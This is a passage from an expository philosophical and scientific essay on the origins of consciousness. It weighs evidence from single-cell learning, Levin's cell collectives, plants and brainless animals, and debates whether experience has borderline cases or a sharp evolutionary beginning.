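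Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, object that Reber and colleagues treat "cognition", "intelligence" and "sentience" as synonyms. Reber and colleagues do this deliberately, to avoid arguments about definitions, but it means that any evidence that a cell processes information counts as evidence that it feels, which is the point in dispute. Robinson and colleagues also argue that if every neuron were conscious, the nervous system could not do so many things unconsciously, such as reflexes. This objection is weaker, because a neuron in the cerebellum, for example, could have feelings that the person knows nothing about.

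### What single cells can learn

Feinberg and Mallatt, like Ginsburg and Jablonka, treat certain kinds of learning as signs of feeling, so it matters what a single cell can learn. In *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution*, Money (2026) quotes the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings, who thought more than a century ago that if amoebae were large enough to watch every day, people would attribute pleasure, pain and hunger to them on the same basis as to a dog.

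The simplest kind of learning is habituation, in which an organism stops reacting to something harmless. *Stentor coeruleus* is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism about a millimetre long that contracts when jolted. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) describes how researchers in San Francisco jolted dishes of these cells once a minute until they stopped contracting. Fatigue does not explain this, because a habituated *Stentor* still contracts if the jolt is stronger. The cells also habituate faster the second time, after resting for an hour or more.

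In the same series of experiments, Rajan, Albright and colleagues looked for the mechanism in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026). Drugs that stop cells from making new proteins impair learning in animals, but they made Stentor habituate faster and remember for longer. Extra calcium in the water improved its learning. A drug that inhibits CaMKII, an enzyme that neurons use in learning, made its habituation slower and weaker. When a trained cell divided, its daughter cells could keep the habituation. Some of the machinery that neurons use for learning may therefore be much older than neurons. But CaMKII also helps regulate the heartbeat, so its presence is not a sign of feeling.

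The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, which spends part of its life as one huge cell with thousands of nuclei, also habituates. The Gist's *Single-Cell Learning* (2016) describes a nine-day experiment in which two groups had to cross a bridge containing a bitter substance, either quinine or caffeine, to reach food, while a third group crossed a plain bridge. The first two groups hesitated initially, but within a few days they crossed about as fast as the third. Slime moulds used to quinine still avoided caffeine, so they had not simply lost their sense of taste.

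### The dispute over association

Scientists have disputed for much longer whether a single cell can link two events, as Pavlov's dogs linked a sound with food. In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) revive the forgotten work of Beatrice Gelber, who trained the single-celled *Paramecium* in the 1950s. She dipped a wire into the culture for 15 seconds at a time, and on every third trial she first coated it with bacteria, which paramecia eat. After the training, more paramecia clung to a clean wire than before. Among paramecia exposed only to a clean wire, the number clinging did not change. In later experiments, trained paramecia kept this response for three hours if she had spaced the trials out, but not if she had crowded them together.

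The psychologist Donald Jensen replied that the bacteria might have made the paramecia more likely to cling to any solid object. Gelber had some evidence against this, because trained paramecia did not approach the wire in the dark, when they presumably could not see it. In The Scientist's *Can Single Cells Learn?*, Gershman says the criticism stuck because people already assumed single cells could not learn.

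Other findings have had problems with controls or replication:

- Paramecia in a narrow tube got faster at escaping by swimming down. But when experimenters put Stentor in a tube with the exit at the top, the cells still swam down more often as the trials went on, so the tube itself may have caused the change.
- In an experiment that *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* discusses, paramecia learned to avoid a vibration that came with an electric shock. The experimenters did not rule out sensitisation, in which the shock makes a cell react more strongly to everything.
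- Jennings reported that *Stentor roeseli* tries a series of responses to repeated irritation, first bending away, then reversing its cilia, contracting and finally detaching itself. Later researchers failed to reproduce this, but they had used another species. Recent experiments with the right species support Jennings.

The best evidence so far of conditioning in single cells comes from amoebae. In an electric field, they normally crawl towards the cathode. In the 2019 article *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, experimenters used a peptide, a fragment of protein, to attract them to the opposite electrode. When the experimenters switched the field on again without the peptide, conditioned amoebae still went towards that electrode, and the effect lasted 44 minutes on average. According to *Cell Motility and Cancer*, the researchers tracked more than 700 cells under various conditions.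 Carrasco-Pujante, Bringas and colleagues (2021) extended the work by comparing species in *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms*. The result is persuasive because the cells went against their usual tendency, but both studies come from the same research group, and an independent replication would make the evidence much stronger.

Gershman's group has since turned to *Stentor coeruleus*. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the cells received a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one, with the pair repeated every 45 seconds. Over the first ten or so pairs, more cells contracted at the weak tap, and then the response faded. We would expect this if the cells learned that the weak tap predicted the strong one while also getting used to both. Sensitisation followed by habituation could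 look similar, so the important comparison is with cells that receive the same taps unpaired.

### How little learning requires

Robinson and colleagues find no convincing evidence that bacteria learn associations. Some bacteria have evolved to prepare for a change in oxygen when the temperature changes, because the two often change together in their surroundings, but individual bacteria don't learn this link. Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* reports memories that last for generations, but a bacterium could keep such a record of past conditions without linking two events.

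*Debunking a myth* goes further and claims that all single cells are capable only of non-associative learning, such as habituation. The experiments on amoebae and *Stentor* have made that claim hard to defend. But critics of cell consciousness do not need the claim, because they can accept that single cells are capable of associative learning and still deny that they feel.

Very simple systems can learn. *Engineering Basal Cognition* presents minimal genetic circuits for habituation, sensitisation and the advantage of spaced over massed training. In principle, networks of chemical reactions can also carry out any computation that a neural network can. If a few interacting genes are enough for habituation, habituation is poor evidence of feeling unless we accept that those genes feel something.

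Single-cell learning is also a problem for Feinberg and Mallatt's inference that remembering a reward means having felt it. An amoeba that crawls the wrong way because it once found an attractive chemical there seems to remember a reward too. They can answer that only complex learning counts, but then memory alone does not show that the reward was felt. Jennings's comparison with the dog remains a reasonable challenge to anyone who infers feeling from behaviour, who must say which behaviour is enough and why.

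### What many cells add

A small cell can react directly to what touches it. In a large body, the skin may be too hot while the gut is empty, and cells that reacted separately would work against each other. *Intercellular communication* (2025) traces the origin of consciousness to this problem. On this account, cells exchange chemical signals about their condition, which together amount to an evaluation of the whole body's state. The first emotions, in this view, were such evaluations, and the organism became a single subject by combining them.

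This explains why a large body needs shared signals, and perhaps why emotions concern the whole animal rather than one organ. But the account gives no reason why the evaluation should be a feeling. Single cells also face the problem of coordination, since an amoeba can meet food at one end and poison at the other. Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*, note that the single cell of *Physarum* can spread over several square metres, so the parts it has to coordinate can be farther apart than those of most animals.

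Size matters because molecules drift very slowly over long distances. The typical time for a molecule to diffuse a distance *x* is

*t* ≈ *x*²/(2*D*)

where *D* measures how fast it diffuses, roughly 10⁻⁹ square metres per second for a small molecule in water. It takes about a twentieth of a second to cross a cell 10 micrometres wide, but about 14 hours to cross a centimetre. A nerve signal travelling at only half a metre per second crosses that centimetre in a fiftieth of a second. An organism can avoid the delay by pumping fluid around, as *Physarum* does, but an animal that has to escape from a predator needs something faster.

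Moving also requires an animal's cells to coordinate. A swimming animal cannot turn left and right at once, so its cells have to act on one decision. This gives the animal a unity of action that a heap of cells lacks, but it would take a further argument to connect that unity with a single point of view.

### Levin's collectives of cells

The biologist Michael Levin has studied how non-neural cells together produce results that none could produce alone. In some of his best-known experiments, his group cut up planarians, flatworms that regrow from small pieces. The group then briefly blocked the gap junctions, channels through which neighbouring cells exchange ions and small molecules. Some pieces grew a head at each end. When the researchers later cut these two-headed worms in plain water, the pieces again grew two heads, although nobody had changed their genes. Levin concludes that the tissue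 stores the body plan partly as a pattern of voltages across cell membranes.

In another experiment, tadpoles with misplaced eyes and jaws still developed into frogs with largely normal faces, because the organs moved along unusual paths until they reached roughly the right places. His group has also let skin cells from frog embryos form small clumps, called xenobots, which have no neurons but swim with beating cilia and close their own wounds.

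Levin compares such systems by the size of the goals they can pursue. A bacterium responds to nearby sugar over a few minutes, whereas a regenerating tissue works towards an anatomy many cells wide over several days. Gap junctions help explain the difference because they let neighbouring cells share internal signals. A cell cannot then easily distinguish its own signals from its neighbour's, so the two respond as one. Levin describes cancer as the reverse process, in which cells lose this connection and pursue only their own growth.

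"Goal" here means a state that the system keeps returning to after a disturbance. A thermostat has a goal in this sense, and Levin places thermostats at the bottom of his scale. Most of this work is about problem-solving rather than experience, but he argues that people who attribute experience to networks of neurons should explain why other networks of cells would not have it.

The planarian results are strong evidence that cells acted as coordinated wholes before there were neurons, but they are harder to interpret as evidence of experience. Cells coordinate in a similar way whenever a cut heals, and the injured person feels the cut but not the cells closing it. The skin's ability to solve this problem gives no particular reason to think it has an experience of its own, though it may have one that the person does not share.

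### Plants and sponges

Plants are the most disputed case of multicellular life without neurons. Reber and colleagues argue that plants are conscious, partly because plants are sensitive to anaesthetics and some make chemicals that people use as anaesthetics. They ask why a plant would react to painkillers if it felt no pain.

Robinson and colleagues make a good case that anaesthetics affect plant cells whether or not plants feel anything, because the drugs act on ion channels and other cell components, many of which plants share with animals. They also note that plants keep compounds such as morphine and cocaine in sealed compartments, away from their living tissue. When an animal bites through, the compounds come out and sedate or poison it.

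Ether can stop a whole plant from responding without killing its cells. *A litmus test for plant consciousness* notes this difference between the plant and its cells and asks when the activity of many cells forms a unified whole. For plants, that is a better question than whether each cell is sentient. *Debunking a myth* points out that some defenders of plant consciousness claim that consciousness began with the first cells and also that it began with the first plants. If every cell is conscious, plant cells are not unusual in being so, and someone still has to show that the plant as a whole is conscious.

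Learning in plants could provide some evidence that neurons are not needed, but the main result did not replicate. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues grew pea seedlings in Y-shaped tubes, where a breeze from a fan predicted which arm the light would come from. Trained seedlings tended to grow towards the arm the fan indicated, even without the light. In 2020 Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants, had the analysis done by someone who did not know how each plant had been trained, and found no such effect.

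Sponges are animals, but they have neither neurons nor muscles. They draw water through their bodies and filter food from it. Some can still clear out debris by slowly contracting their whole body. Glass sponges stop pumping when something disturbs them. They do this with an electrical impulse that travels through their fused tissue at about a quarter of a centimetre per second, nearly 200 times slower than the slowest nerve signals mentioned earlier. Robinson and colleagues say there is no evidence of consciousness in sponges, plants or fungi.

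The absence of evidence does not settle the matter, but there is better evidence of associative learning in an amoeba than in any plant or sponge. If learning is a guide to feeling, then having many cells does not by itself make an organism more likely to feel.

### Nerves without a brain

Jellyfish and sea anemones have neurons but no central brain. The box jellyfish *Tripedalia cystophora*, about a centimetre across, hunts among mangrove roots and judges how far away a root is by how dark it looks. The Transmitter's *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn* describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers put jellyfish in a round tank with pale grey stripes on the wall. The jellyfish treated the stripes as distant roots and kept bumping into them. Within about seven minutes, they were keeping further away and colliding half as often.

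The researchers then removed one of the jellyfish's four rhopalia, small sensory structures that each carry eyes and about a thousand neurons. They showed the rhopalium moving grey bars, and it did not respond. After they paired the bars with weak electrical pulses that imitated a collision, it began to send the signals that make a jellyfish turn away.

In another experiment from 2023, researchers at the University of Fribourg paired light with an electric shock for the starlet sea anemone, *Nematostella vectensis*. The anemones began to contract in response to the light alone, while animals in the control groups did not. Brittle stars, relatives of starfish that also lack a central brain, can learn a similar association. Julia Notar fed eight of them in the dark every day and another eight in the light. After two weeks, the first group came out of hiding when the lights went off, while the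 second group mostly did not.

These experiments rule out the idea that associative learning needs a brain, but they fall well short of showing unlimited associative learning (UAL).

The isolated rhopalium also makes it hard to treat simple learning as a sign of a conscious animal. If the learning shows that something felt the collision, the subject would seem to be the rhopalium, and an intact jellyfish might contain four subjects. A simpler explanation is that a thousand neurons can learn to avoid a grey bar without feeling anything, just as a rat's isolated spinal cord presumably feels nothing when it learns to avoid a shock.

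### Did neurons evolve more than once?

Anyone who thinks neurons are necessary for experience has to say what counts as a neuron. Comb jellies, transparent sea animals that swim with rows of cilia, are the difficult case. They have nerves but seem to lack several common chemical messengers, including serotonin and dopamine. In 2014 Leonid Moroz and colleagues argued from the comb jelly genome that these animals had evolved neurons independently of other animals.

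The argument depends partly on the animal family tree. If sponges were the first lineage to branch off from all other animals, neurons could have evolved once, after the split. If comb jellies branched off first, either neurons evolved twice or the ancestors of sponges had them and lost them. A 2023 study of how genes are arranged on chromosomes supported comb jellies as the first branch, but a 2025 analysis by Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King supported sponges. Microscope images have complicated the question by showing that many neurons in the comb jelly's nerve net are fused together, whereas most neurons in other animals are separate cells that communicate across synapses.

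There may be no sharp answer, because some parts of neurons evolved before neurons did. Sponges, which have no neurons, have many of the genes that neurons use at synapses, and the single-celled Stentor uses calcium and CaMKII, as neurons do. Similar cells could have evolved twice from the same inherited parts.

If it did, the claim that experience needs neurons is ambiguous. It could mean that experience needs cells from one lineage, but it is hard to see why ancestry should matter. More plausibly, it means that experience needs cells that send fast, specific signals and change with use, as neurons do. But then any other cells that did the same job would be enough, and so might parts that were not cells.

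### Does a conscious thing have to be alive?

The philosopher Evan Thompson argues in *Mind in Life* (2007) that life and mind share the same basic organisation. He builds on autopoiesis, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced to describe how a living thing continually produces the parts that keep it going. A bacterium's chemical reactions, for example, make the membrane that holds them in. The bacterium must keep doing this or die, so some things are good for it and others bad. Sugar, for instance, is food only in relation to an organism that can live on it. Thompson uses "sense-making" to describe how an organism acts according to what is good or bad for it.

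His view gives a reason to connect value with life that does not depend on an organism's intelligence. But something can be good for an organism without feeling good to it, as fertiliser is for a rose. Thompson recognises this difference, and in 2022 he concluded that a plausible case can be made that all life is sentient, but that the question remains open.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a more restricted claim, which he calls biological naturalism. In the version Pober and Schwitzgebel quote in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, consciousness "depends on intrinsic properties of its material biological basis". Seth thinks that brains evolved first of all to keep bodies alive, and that emotions are the brain's predictions about the body's condition. He also thinks that what a brain does cannot be cleanly separated from its tissue, whereas a computer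 program can run on different machines. He points out that a simulated storm does not make anything wet. In his view, life may be necessary for consciousness, but it is not enough.

Functionalists reply that although a simulated storm makes nothing wet, a simulated calculation is a real calculation. If experience consists in what a system does, a copy that did the same things would be conscious. The storm comparison is therefore persuasive only to someone who already thinks that experience is more like wetness than like calculation. The role of bodily regulation is better evidence that consciousness depends on life, but it mainly concerns the emotions of animals that have bodies to regulate, and it is less clear why seeing blue should depend on being alive.

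The best-known argument for functionalism is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace the neurons in someone's brain one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. The person would behave as before and report no change. Functionalists argue that it would be odd if experience faded while the person went on sincerely describing it.

The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Ned Block reply that no chip could do exactly the same job as a neuron. A neuron responds to tens of thousands of ion channels, to nitric oxide that passes straight through membranes, to blood flow and to the neighbouring glial cells, and small differences in timing can have large effects. Probably only another neuron could match all this. Pober and Schwitzgebel accept the reply but think it shows only that a mind just like ours may need neurons like ours, while a different kind of mind might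 need something else.

### The argument from other planets

Pober and Schwitzgebel argue in three steps that experience does not depend on the chemistry of life on Earth:

1. Over its history, the observable universe contains at least a thousand species with roughly human abilities to pursue goals, communicate and cooperate. That is one for every billion galaxies, far below most scientists' estimates.
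2. These species are made of substantially different materials. Life on Earth uses twenty amino acids, but there are about 10⁵⁴ possible sets, and researchers have found thousands that seem at least as good in important respects. On some planets, life might use sulphuric acid instead of water and make much more use of silicon.
3. Some of the species that differ from us in this way are conscious.

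The third step rests on what Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) call the Copernican principle of consciousness. Astronomers assume, unless they have evidence to the contrary, that Earth does not occupy a special place in the universe. We should likewise assume that we are not special among species with similar abilities. They therefore suppose that at least 20% of those species are conscious, since we would be remarkably lucky to be among the conscious ones if only 2% were. That makes at least 200 of the thousand, and they think it unlikely that all of them share our chemistry.

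The appeal to luck is questionable. Only a conscious being can wonder whether it was lucky to be conscious, so we would find ourselves in a conscious species however rare such species were. Our being conscious is therefore no evidence of how common they are. Pober and Schwitzgebel's second reason avoids this problem. They think a boundary between conscious and unconscious species should match an important difference in their abilities, and they see no reason why different chemistry would always bring such a difference. Functionalists will find this natural, but Seth could reply that experience depends on more than abilities.

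The conclusion is still believable because it is modest. It would be surprising if feeling depended on having exactly our twenty amino acids, and neither Thompson nor Seth has given a reason to think it does. But every species in the argument is alive. An alien with silicon in its proteins could still maintain itself, fear injury and die, so the argument counts against tying experience to Earth's chemistry, but not against the claim that a conscious thing must be alive.

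Pober and Schwitzgebel expect an alien with human abilities to need billions of cells, or something equivalent, because it would have to be large and have specialised parts. They also expect some of those parts to function as neurons, whatever they are made of, by sending signals well and changing their responses over time. However, this is a claim about what complex behaviour requires, and a simpler creature might feel something without being capable of such behaviour.

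Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about whether the argument extends to computers. Pober thinks we should assume that a material cannot support consciousness until we have reason to think it can, and the argument gives no such reason for today's chips. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we allow for conscious life with a different chemistry, it is arbitrary to exclude silicon chips in advance if they can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour.

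## Whether there was a first conscious system

Biologists disagree about whether experience began with the first cells, the first nervous systems or some later kind of brain. But all of these evolved in small steps, so it is hard to see how any one organism could have been the first to have experiences.

### Four assumptions that cannot all be true

Take a woman alive today, her mother, her grandmother and so on, back to the earliest animals about 600 million years ago. If each generation lasted a year on average, the line would have about 600 million members. Many people would accept four assumptions about it:

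1. **Gradual change:** each animal differs only slightly from its mother.
2. **Dependence:** experience depends on biology, and no slight biological difference separates an animal that definitely has experience from one that definitely has none.
3. **Sharpness:** every animal either definitely has some experience or definitely has none.
4. **A beginning:** the oldest animal in the line had no experience, and the youngest has some.

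These assumptions are inconsistent. If the animals are numbered from oldest to youngest, animal 1 had no experience and the last one has some. If there are no cases in between having experience and lacking it, some animal *k* must have had experience while its mother, animal *k* − 1, had none. By the first assumption the two were almost identical, but by the second no such pair can exist.

The second assumption is much stronger than supervenience, which requires only some physical difference between mother and daughter, such as a single altered gene. Someone who thinks experience is weakly emergent can therefore accept that animal *k* existed, but it would be odd for so slight a change to matter so much.

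Lee (2025), in *Rethinking the Motivation for Russellian Panpsychism*, looks for a natural boundary for consciousness among our relatives. Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours but longer and less rounded, and it would be strange if experience depended on brain shape. Gorillas have much smaller brains than people, but the human brain has about as many cells as expected for a primate of our size. Lee finds only arbitrary boundaries until the first living things.

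The boundary between living and nonliving things may be no sharper, because life probably began gradually too. Lee also moves quickly from mammals to the question of which animals have brains at all, and mostly skips the part of the evolutionary tree where Feinberg and Mallatt, and Ginsburg and Jablonka, place their thresholds for consciousness.

### Schwitzgebel's four options

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues that there are only four possible views about which things are conscious.

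| Option | Assumption it rejects |
|---|---|
| Nothing is conscious | A beginning, because even the youngest animal has no experience |
| Everything is conscious | A beginning, because even the oldest animal had experience |
| A sharp line separates conscious things from the rest | Dependence, in the strong form above |
| Some things are borderline cases | Sharpness |

The first two options don't entirely avoid the choice between the others. If an electron has experience, a panpsychist has to say whether every pair of electrons and every scattered collection of particles does too. If they all do, each particle in a person's body belongs to perhaps 10 to the power of 10⁷⁹ conscious systems. If only some do, the boundary between them and the rest is either sharp or vague. Someone who denies that anything has experience presumably still thinks people have some mental ability that stones lack,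 and can ask whether the boundary of that ability is sharp or vague.

Schwitzgebel's main argument is that most scientific theories base consciousness on something that varies by degree, which allows borderline cases. Baldness, for example, depends on how much hair a man has, and no single hair makes the difference, so he can be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. The electron in a hydrogen atom, by contrast, is either in its lowest energy state or not, leaving aside quantum superpositions. Workspace theorists do not say exactly how many brain systems must receive a piece of information, or for how long, and Ginsburg and Jablonka do not say exactly how flexible an animal's learning must be. Nothing in either theory would justify an exact cut-off.

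A defender of the sharp line might say that the first experience was tiny. Having one cent is different from having no money, though it makes almost no practical difference. Schwitzgebel calls this the "luminous penny" view and asks which animal had so little experience. A lizard has complex vision, so if it sees anything consciously, it presumably sees more than a grey dot. He says the same about ants and snails. Finding a small enough experience would mean considering systems almost as simple as a thermostat, and the view that those are conscious is close to panpsychism.

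This is less convincing than his main argument, because it assumes that an animal's experience is about as rich as its senses. An early animal might have had good eyes that worked unconsciously, as in blindsight, and felt nothing except a faint ache when injured.

### Whether a faint experience can be borderline

The usual objection to borderline experience is that nobody can imagine it. Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares experience to a light, which is on however dimly it shines. Lee argues that there cannot be a "semi-something" that it is like to be a snail, because a semi-something is already something. Schwitzgebel himself wrote in a blog post, *One reason I'm worried about my concept* (2009), that he could imagine a bottle hanging half out of a backpack, but not a creature that was a borderline case of having experiences.

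Opponents of borderline experience have tried to turn this intuition into an argument. In *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008), the philosopher Michael Antony sets out conditions for conceiving of borderline cases and argues that the concept "conscious state" doesn't meet some of them. We can conceive of borderline baldness, for example, by picturing a row of men with less and less hair. As Schwitzgebel explains the argument, consciousness has no counterpart to hair. A point of view can't fill that role because anything that has one is already conscious, and the number of connections in a brain can't because the concept of consciousness leaves open whether experience is physical. Antony also warns against mistaking hazy or fleeting experiences for borderline ones.

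Simon thinks that every borderline case has a description that would show any competent speaker why it is borderline. Someone who learns that a man is 5 feet 10 inches tall can see why he is borderline tall. But people can conceive of a zombie, a creature that feels nothing but is physically identical to a conscious one. However much we learn about a snail's nerves, we can still conceive of a creature with the same nerves and no experience. So no physical description could show us that the snail is a borderline case of consciousness.

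Lee summarises an argument by Philip Goff, which starts from the theory that words are vague because speakers have never chosen between several exact meanings. "Bald" could mean having hair on less than 25% of the scalp, or less than 10%. "Has experience" does not seem to have several exact meanings to choose from. Goff concludes that dualists who accept this theory of vagueness need psychophysical laws with exact thresholds. He finds such laws so implausible that he thinks these dualists should accept that all large objects are conscious.

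Schwitzgebel replies that the demand to imagine a borderline experience is self-defeating. People normally imagine a mental state by imagining what it is like, but there is nothing definite that a borderline state is like, so anyone who tries will imagine either a faint experience or none. It is like looking for borderline bald men through a filter that shows only the definitely bald ones. He thinks Antony and Simon have shown at most that our concept of consciousness is incomplete. In 1500, people might have wrongly expected a gradual series of metals between lead and gold and a sharp line between living and lifeless things.

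This is a good reply. We would fail to imagine borderline experience whether or not it existed, so our failure is poor evidence against it. The archangel's failure to deduce the smell of ammonia was poor evidence for the same reason.

But Schwitzgebel cannot point to a clear example either. He suggests land snails, fetuses, people waking from anaesthesia, and images shown slightly too briefly to see clearly, without insisting on any of them. His argument assumes that experience consists in, or arises from, something that comes in degrees. A strong emergentist could answer that a basic law may contain an exact threshold, just as the laws of physics contain exact constants. The law would have to define its threshold in terms of particles or fields, because the boundaries of a neuron are vague, and those of a workspace are even vaguer.

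### Tye's consciousness that was always there

The philosopher Michael Tye was for years one of the best-known defenders of a physical theory of experience. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism* (2023), he explains how the problem of borderline cases changed his mind.

Tye argues that apparent examples of borderline experience are really cases where it is unclear what someone is experiencing. A dental patient whose anaesthetic hasn't fully worked may not know whether she feels pain or pressure, but she definitely feels something. Someone straining to hear a very faint tone is at least hearing silence. As evidence that people do hear silence, Tye cites an experiment on an illusion in which one long sound seems longer than two short ones of the same total length. The experiment found that the same illusion occurs with silences.

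All these people are awake, however, and definitely conscious of many other things while they are unsure about one experience. We can therefore learn little from these examples about a snail or an early worm, which might have no definite experiences at all.

From sharpness, Tye argues as follows:

1. Experience has no borderline cases.
2. Every plausible physical candidate for experience does have them. Francis Crick and Christof Koch, for example, once linked consciousness to brain oscillations of about 40 hertz. A frequency of 40.0001 hertz would be just as good a candidate as exactly 40, and experience cannot be identical to both.
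3. Experience is therefore not identical to any of these physical things.
4. If it was something new and non-physical, it must have appeared suddenly and without explanation when some vaguely defined physical condition was met, which is very hard to believe.
5. So it never emerged, and has been present in the basic constituents of matter all along.

Tye calls this basic ingredient "consciousness*", with an asterisk because it is not yet ordinary consciousness. It has no content and comes in only one kind. A complex state becomes conscious by inheriting consciousness* from its parts, which happens only if the state is in a global workspace. Tye compares this to graceful dancers, who form a graceful group only if they are arranged in the right way. A rock therefore has no experience, even though its particles have consciousness*. When a state is conscious, what the experience is like depends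 on what the state represents, such as the colour red.

According to Schwitzgebel, Tye's 2021 book allowed borderline cases of animal consciousness, because it can be unclear whether an animal has the right cognitive arrangement. In his later article, Tye now holds that consciousness* passes to a state only when that state is *definitely* in the workspace, so every animal is either conscious or not.

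Closer to Truth's *Tye's Irreducible Consciousness* reports that several critics, including Papineau, think the original problem returns here. It is often vague whether a state is in a workspace, so it would be arbitrary for consciousness* to pass to one state and not to another that is nearly identical. Tye responds with the analogy of a nightclub that admits only good-looking people. Someone who is borderline good-looking doesn't get in, so everyone is definitely inside or outside.

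But "definitely good-looking" also has borderline cases. A doorman can settle them by deciding, but in nature, that would take a law with an exact threshold. If such a law is acceptable, a strong emergentist can have one without giving electrons any extra property. Even if consciousness* is as old as matter, the theory still requires an animal *k*, the first whose brain states received it, and its mother's brain was almost the same.

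### The argument from continuity

Others have argued from the fact that evolution is gradual. In a commentary on Reber's theory of conscious cells, the psychologist Max Velmans objects that the theory has consciousness appear suddenly in cells that have flexible walls and can move. He thinks every theory that gives consciousness a starting point needs a "miracle" of this kind. He suggests instead that consciousness is as basic as matter and energy, and that its forms evolved together with the forms of matter.

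Davoody Beni and Pietarinen (2026), in *TAMING of the abrupt emergence*, defend a more modest conclusion, which they call the continuity of mind and describe as loosely panpsychist. They combine the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of how comprehension grew out of competence, the ability to do things without understanding them, with Michael Levin's "technological approach to minds everywhere" (TAME), which treats groups of cells as problem-solvers. On their view, collective intelligence occurs throughout evolution, and consciousness developed smoothly, without an abrupt start. They think this holds for engineered systems as well as evolved ones.

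Levin's flatworms and the habituating slime moulds are strong evidence for continuity in problem-solving, but it does not follow that experience goes back equally far. A gradual process can produce something that was entirely absent at the start. For example, a single grain of sand is not a heap to any degree, but adding grains one at a time eventually makes a heap. Velmans's conclusion follows only if experience, unlike a heap, cannot have borderline cases. Without that assumption, continuity equally supports a long period in which experience was neither definitely present nor definitely absent.

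### Godfrey-Smith's gradualism

In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, Godfrey-Smith (2021) tries to describe stages at which experience was partly present. He is a materialist, and he expects such stages because he thinks it would look like dualism if experience suddenly switched on while nervous systems changed smoothly.

Godfrey-Smith begins with a human example, someone who drives a familiar road while thinking about something else. Some psychologists would say that the driver doesn't experience the road at all. Godfrey-Smith thinks the road, the hardness of the seat, hunger, mood and tiredness all contribute to how it feels to be the driver at that moment. He calls this whole an "experiential profile". Attention brings part of it into focus, but he suspects the broad background is older than working memory and focused attention. These would then have changed the character of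 experience in our ancestors without creating it.

A profile can vary in many ways, so animals need not fall on a single scale from less to more conscious. Godfrey-Smith compares this to biological complexity, where one organism can have a more complicated anatomy and another a more complicated life cycle without either being more complex overall.

Gradualism also doesn't settle how old experience is. In a "shallow" version, it arose slowly but late, perhaps as the cerebral cortex developed. In a "deep" version, it began to take shape with the earliest nervous systems or before. A deep gradualist need not say that bacteria are conscious, just as someone who points out that height comes in degrees does not thereby make more people tall. Godfrey-Smith tentatively defends a deep version with these stages:

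1. All cells sense their surroundings and respond in ways that serve their needs. This gives them a very thin kind of point of view.
2. Nervous systems evolve in animals built roughly like jellyfish and polyps, mainly to coordinate movement. The polyp *Hydra* has several separate nerve nets that produce rhythms of their own, with little integration between them.
3. Animals with left and right sides develop activity that spreads across the whole brain and reflects what the animal is doing. Their brains also begin to allow for the effects of the animal's own movements on its senses, and so to separate self from surroundings.
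4. In the Cambrian, animals with better eyes hunt and flee from each other. Information from several senses now changes this brain-wide activity together, which gives the animal something like an experiential profile.

The third stage already includes the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons but uses some of them to take its own movements into account. Feinberg and Mallatt class roundworms as unconscious. Godfrey-Smith can instead say that a worm has some of the features that make up experience and lacks others, and that there may be no further fact about whether it is conscious.

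Critics can accept all these stages and still hold that each animal either has experience or does not, even if animals differ greatly in what they experience. The philosopher Tim Bayne and colleagues argued in 2016 that having a subjective point of view, like being a member of the United Nations, does not come in degrees.

Godfrey-Smith answers that a point of view can become more or less definite. He also compares experience to life, which biologists now treat as a cluster of capacities. Viruses have only some of these capacities, although people once thought that everything must be either alive or not.

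Tye rejects this comparison. "Living" means having enough of certain features, such as growing and reproducing, so it has borderline cases. Experience has no such definition, which is the explanatory gap again. An animal can have part of an experience if experience is only a cluster of biological capacities, but if it is something further, having half the capacities does not mean having half an experience. Godfrey-Smith's history therefore shows how a materialist could explain consciousness without a first conscious animal, but it gives little reason to become a materialist. He says that much of it describes only how experience could have evolved.

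### A physical threshold

Consciousness could have started suddenly even if nervous systems evolved gradually, without any additional laws of nature. As water cools, it changes very little until it reaches 0 °C, and then it freezes. Physicists call such a change a phase transition, and nervous systems might have passed through something similar.

The mathematics of random networks shows how a small change in the parts can transform the whole. Suppose that a very large number of cells are linked at random, with an average of *c* links per cell. The proportion *S* of cells that belong to the largest connected group is the largest solution of

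*S* = 1 − e^(−*cS*)

| Average links per cell (*c*) | Share of cells in the largest group (*S*) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2.0 | 80% |

With fewer than one link per cell, the network is in small fragments. Just above one link per cell, a single connected group starts to spread across the network, so a signal could reach distant parts. If experience required such a group, evolution could have added links slowly and still produced a definite starting point. The group would also start small, rather like the luminous penny. Brains are not random networks, and nobody has established that experience depends on anything so simple, but the model shows that the second of the four assumptions is not obvious.

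The threshold is perfectly sharp only in an infinite network. In a network of 100,000 cells, the change is spread over a few per cent on either side of one link per cell. Schwitzgebel makes the same point about ice, which takes time to form and passes through intermediate states. An ordinary physical threshold could therefore make the borderline period very short, but could not eliminate it. That should be enough for a biologist who wants to date the origin of consciousness, though not for Tye or Simon, who think borderline cases are impossible.

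Schwitzgebel also thinks the evidence is against a perfectly sharp transition. When water freezes, many of its properties change together. Waking up is a similar, fairly sudden change, but it doesn't mark the start of experience, because people dream. People under anaesthesia pass through intermediate states, and their brain networks do not all change at once. Living animals have a nearly continuous range of abilities, and nobody has found a moment when a fetus suddenly changes in every relevant way. A defender of a sharp transition could say that experience switches on while little else changes, but then experience would seem to have almost no effects, and researchers could not detect its arrival.

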